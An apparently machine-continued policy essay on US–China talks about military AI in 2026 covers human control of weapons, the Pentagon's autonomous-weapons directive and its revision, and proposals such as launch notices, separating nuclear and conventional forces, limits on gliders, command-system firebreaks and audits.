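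In May 2026 the Chinese and American presidents agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in talks planned for September.

China and the United States made more specific commitments at the September summit in Washington. Both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They scheduled an AI dialogue for November. China's foreign ministry said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises, but gave few details in its one-page statement.

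An incident channel could help if, for example, an autonomous American ship collided with a Chinese one. CNAS uses a similar case to argue that talks would help each country tell an accident from an attack. A message attributing the collision to software would give both governments a reason to wait while they investigated, though it would not prove the cause and the other side might suspect an excuse.

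Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described the result on television the next day, in remarks that Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes at length. He gave the agreement three different scopes. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". And "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". (Bessent said "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.)

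These three promises differ in scope. The first covers an air-defence battery that fires automatically at an incoming missile, but the other two probably do not. A single strike on a radar might not count as a "major" operation, yet it could make an enemy fear for its nuclear forces. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who switches on a swarm of drones in the morning is involved in whatever they attack in the afternoon.

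Still, the Trump–Xi agreement goes further than the Biden–Xi statement in one respect, because it covers conventional operations. Neither government has explained how it will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's (2026) article, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Bessent's remarks alone do not establish that Beijing accepts the same wording. Caution is warranted because, after the Beijing summit in May, the White House said the presidents had agreed on Iran's nuclear weapons and the denuclearisation of North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. China's 2025 white paper is broadly consistent with Bessent's account, but it predates the Shenzhen meeting, and its sentence on human control does not distinguish between major and minor operations.

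According to CNAS, sceptics of such talks think any agreement would bind the United States more than China, and cite China's poor compliance with a 2015 cybersecurity deal. CNAS replies that Washington already has a published policy on military AI, so its diplomats can press China on conduct without giving up much. That policy is under revision, however, which weakens the reply.

### The Pentagon's directive

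Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, requires that the people in charge of a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Liang notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Michael Horowitz, then responsible for the policy at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that senior reviewers were "ultimately making the call" on proposed weapons.

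The reviews take place before formal development and again before the military fields a weapon. According to a letter to the defence secretary from Senator Gallego's office (2026), the weapon must be shown to work as intended, stay within a defined area, allow operators to end its mission and resist enemy manipulation. The Pentagon can waive a review in urgent cases, but a statute recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires it to tell Congress within 30 days and give its reasons.

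Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive also covers weapons that choose their own targets and sets out how the Pentagon may approve them.

It also covers weapons in much more detail than the software that proposes targets for them. If a program picks 50 targets and an officer approves them all in ten minutes, the missiles that hit them count as only semi-autonomous. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. That would bring much of the AI that matters for crisis stability under the review process, but it would also require many more reviews.

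President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllable means someone can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would meet that standard, so the memorandum does not require a person to approve each attack.

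The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. It also cancels a memorandum that President Biden issued in 2024, along with "associated guidance". That guidance appears to include a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from nuclear decisions. If so, the framework's ban no longer applies to agencies. The promise in the May 2026 national report and the policy in the 2025 law remain.

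The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. This requirement followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercion. The military can reasonably argue that a supplier should not be able to switch off its software in a war. But the requirement means that outsiders cannot rely on companies' terms of use to keep AI out of particular weapons, which makes the directive more important.

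Gallego objected to the speed of the revision. He wrote that a rushed weapon might kill American or allied troops, and that an enemy might trick one into hitting civilians so that the host country would expel American forces.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* noted in early September that the deadline fell that week. Three months later, the January 2023 directive still appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without publishing it, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, has changed. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the memo came exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

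### Announcing launches

The simplest proposal is for China, Russia and the United States to announce missile launches in advance. Russia and the United States already do so for long-range ballistic missiles, and Russia and China have had a similar agreement since 2009, but China and the United States have no such agreement. A new one could fill that gap and also cover shorter-range missiles and gliders.

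Compliance would be easy to check, since satellites detect the launches and each country could compare them with the notices it received. But a notice would not show what a missile carries, and a country planning a surprise attack would not announce it. The agreement would therefore help mainly with tests and exercises.

It could also make a missing notice more alarming. Suppose an officer thinks that an unexplained launch has a 2 per cent chance of being an attack. If countries announce 95 per cent of their harmless launches and no attacks, the chance that an unannounced launch is an attack rises to

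0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29 per cent.

A good agreement would also need a way to confirm that each notice had reached the right people, because Norway's 1995 notice about its research rocket did not.

China is the most likely to object, because it has traditionally relied on secrecy to protect a smaller force. But its notice to Washington before its Pacific missile test in September 2024 suggests that it does not reject the idea entirely.

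### Separating nuclear from conventional forces

China could base its nuclear DF-26s away from its conventional ones, and all three countries could stop using the same radars and satellites for nuclear warning and conventional war. These changes would address entanglement more directly than any other proposal, but they would be harder to verify. Satellite photographs of a base don't show which warheads are inside. Under New START, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not a nuclear warhead. Similar inspections could show that a base held no nuclear warheads that day, but they couldn't rule out warheads arriving the next week.

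Separating nuclear launchers from conventional ones would reduce the chance of an accidental attack on nuclear weapons, but China's military would have a serious objection, because separation would also make a deliberate attack easier. If 20 of 100 launchers were nuclear and all were mixed together, an attacker who wanted to be sure of destroying the nuclear ones would have to hit all 100. If China moved the 20 to their own bases and the attacker found out, it would have to hit only those 20.

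The United States would object to the cost of a second set of warning satellites, which it would need because its existing ones also support conventional missile defence. Separate satellites would do little good unless an enemy could tell the two sets apart and chose to spare the nuclear ones.

### Limiting gliders

A treaty could cap the number of gliders or ban flight tests. Countries can use satellites to count Avangard's silos and detect test launches. Counting DF-17s and Dark Eagles would be much harder, because their launchers are mobile and can be hidden in tunnels or sheds.

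Gliders are also hard to define. A country could test a manoeuvrable warhead that started steering a little earlier each time, and there is no obvious point at which it would become a glider.

Russia, the United States and China each have a reason to refuse a limit on hypersonic gliders. Russia regards Avangard as insurance against American missile defences and would probably demand limits on Golden Dome in return. The United States wants conventional gliders for regional wars and has argued that such weapons should stay outside nuclear treaties. China would have to give up part of what the Pentagon calls the world's leading hypersonic arsenal, and it has long refused to join nuclear limits while its nuclear force is much smaller than theirs. A limit on gliders alone would also add little warning time, because a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory can arrive just as soon.

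### Firebreaks and audits

Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. One version would be a one-way link that let conventional command software send data to the nuclear network for people to examine, but not change alert levels or targets there. Another would block any nuclear message that lacked a code from a human officer.

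Foreign inspectors could not verify this with confidence, because the software is among a country's most closely guarded secrets and a government could show them one program and run another. Commanders would also worry that a faulty firebreak might block a genuine order, or that an enemy might learn how to trigger it.

But a firebreak does not depend on trust the way a limit on missiles does. A country that launched by mistake would suffer the retaliation itself, so it gains from a good firebreak whether or not its rival has one. The best use of talks may be to compare designs and faults, as engineers do after air accidents. Kimball also wants governments to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would reduce the time pressure on whatever software they use. Supporters of launch on warning would resist, because they think such plans deter an attack on the silos.

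Audits would check whether the rules work in practice. Kimball calls for military officials to report regularly on AI in nuclear operations and for independent auditors to examine them. The Senate committee's draft includes some of what these audits need. It would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses.

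Auditors with security clearances could verify a good deal in the United States. GAO and DOT&E already examine secret weapons and publish useful findings, as they have with Dark Eagle. The Pentagon might object that audits would cause delays and reveal its software's weaknesses to enemies, although the details could stay classified. Money is a more immediate obstacle. The Senate draft would make DOT&E responsible for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

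Foreign governments would learn less from such audits, since they would have to trust the auditors. The United States would also reveal more than its rivals if China and Russia published nothing similar. It could still benefit from the audits, because its own officers will have to decide whether to trust the software.
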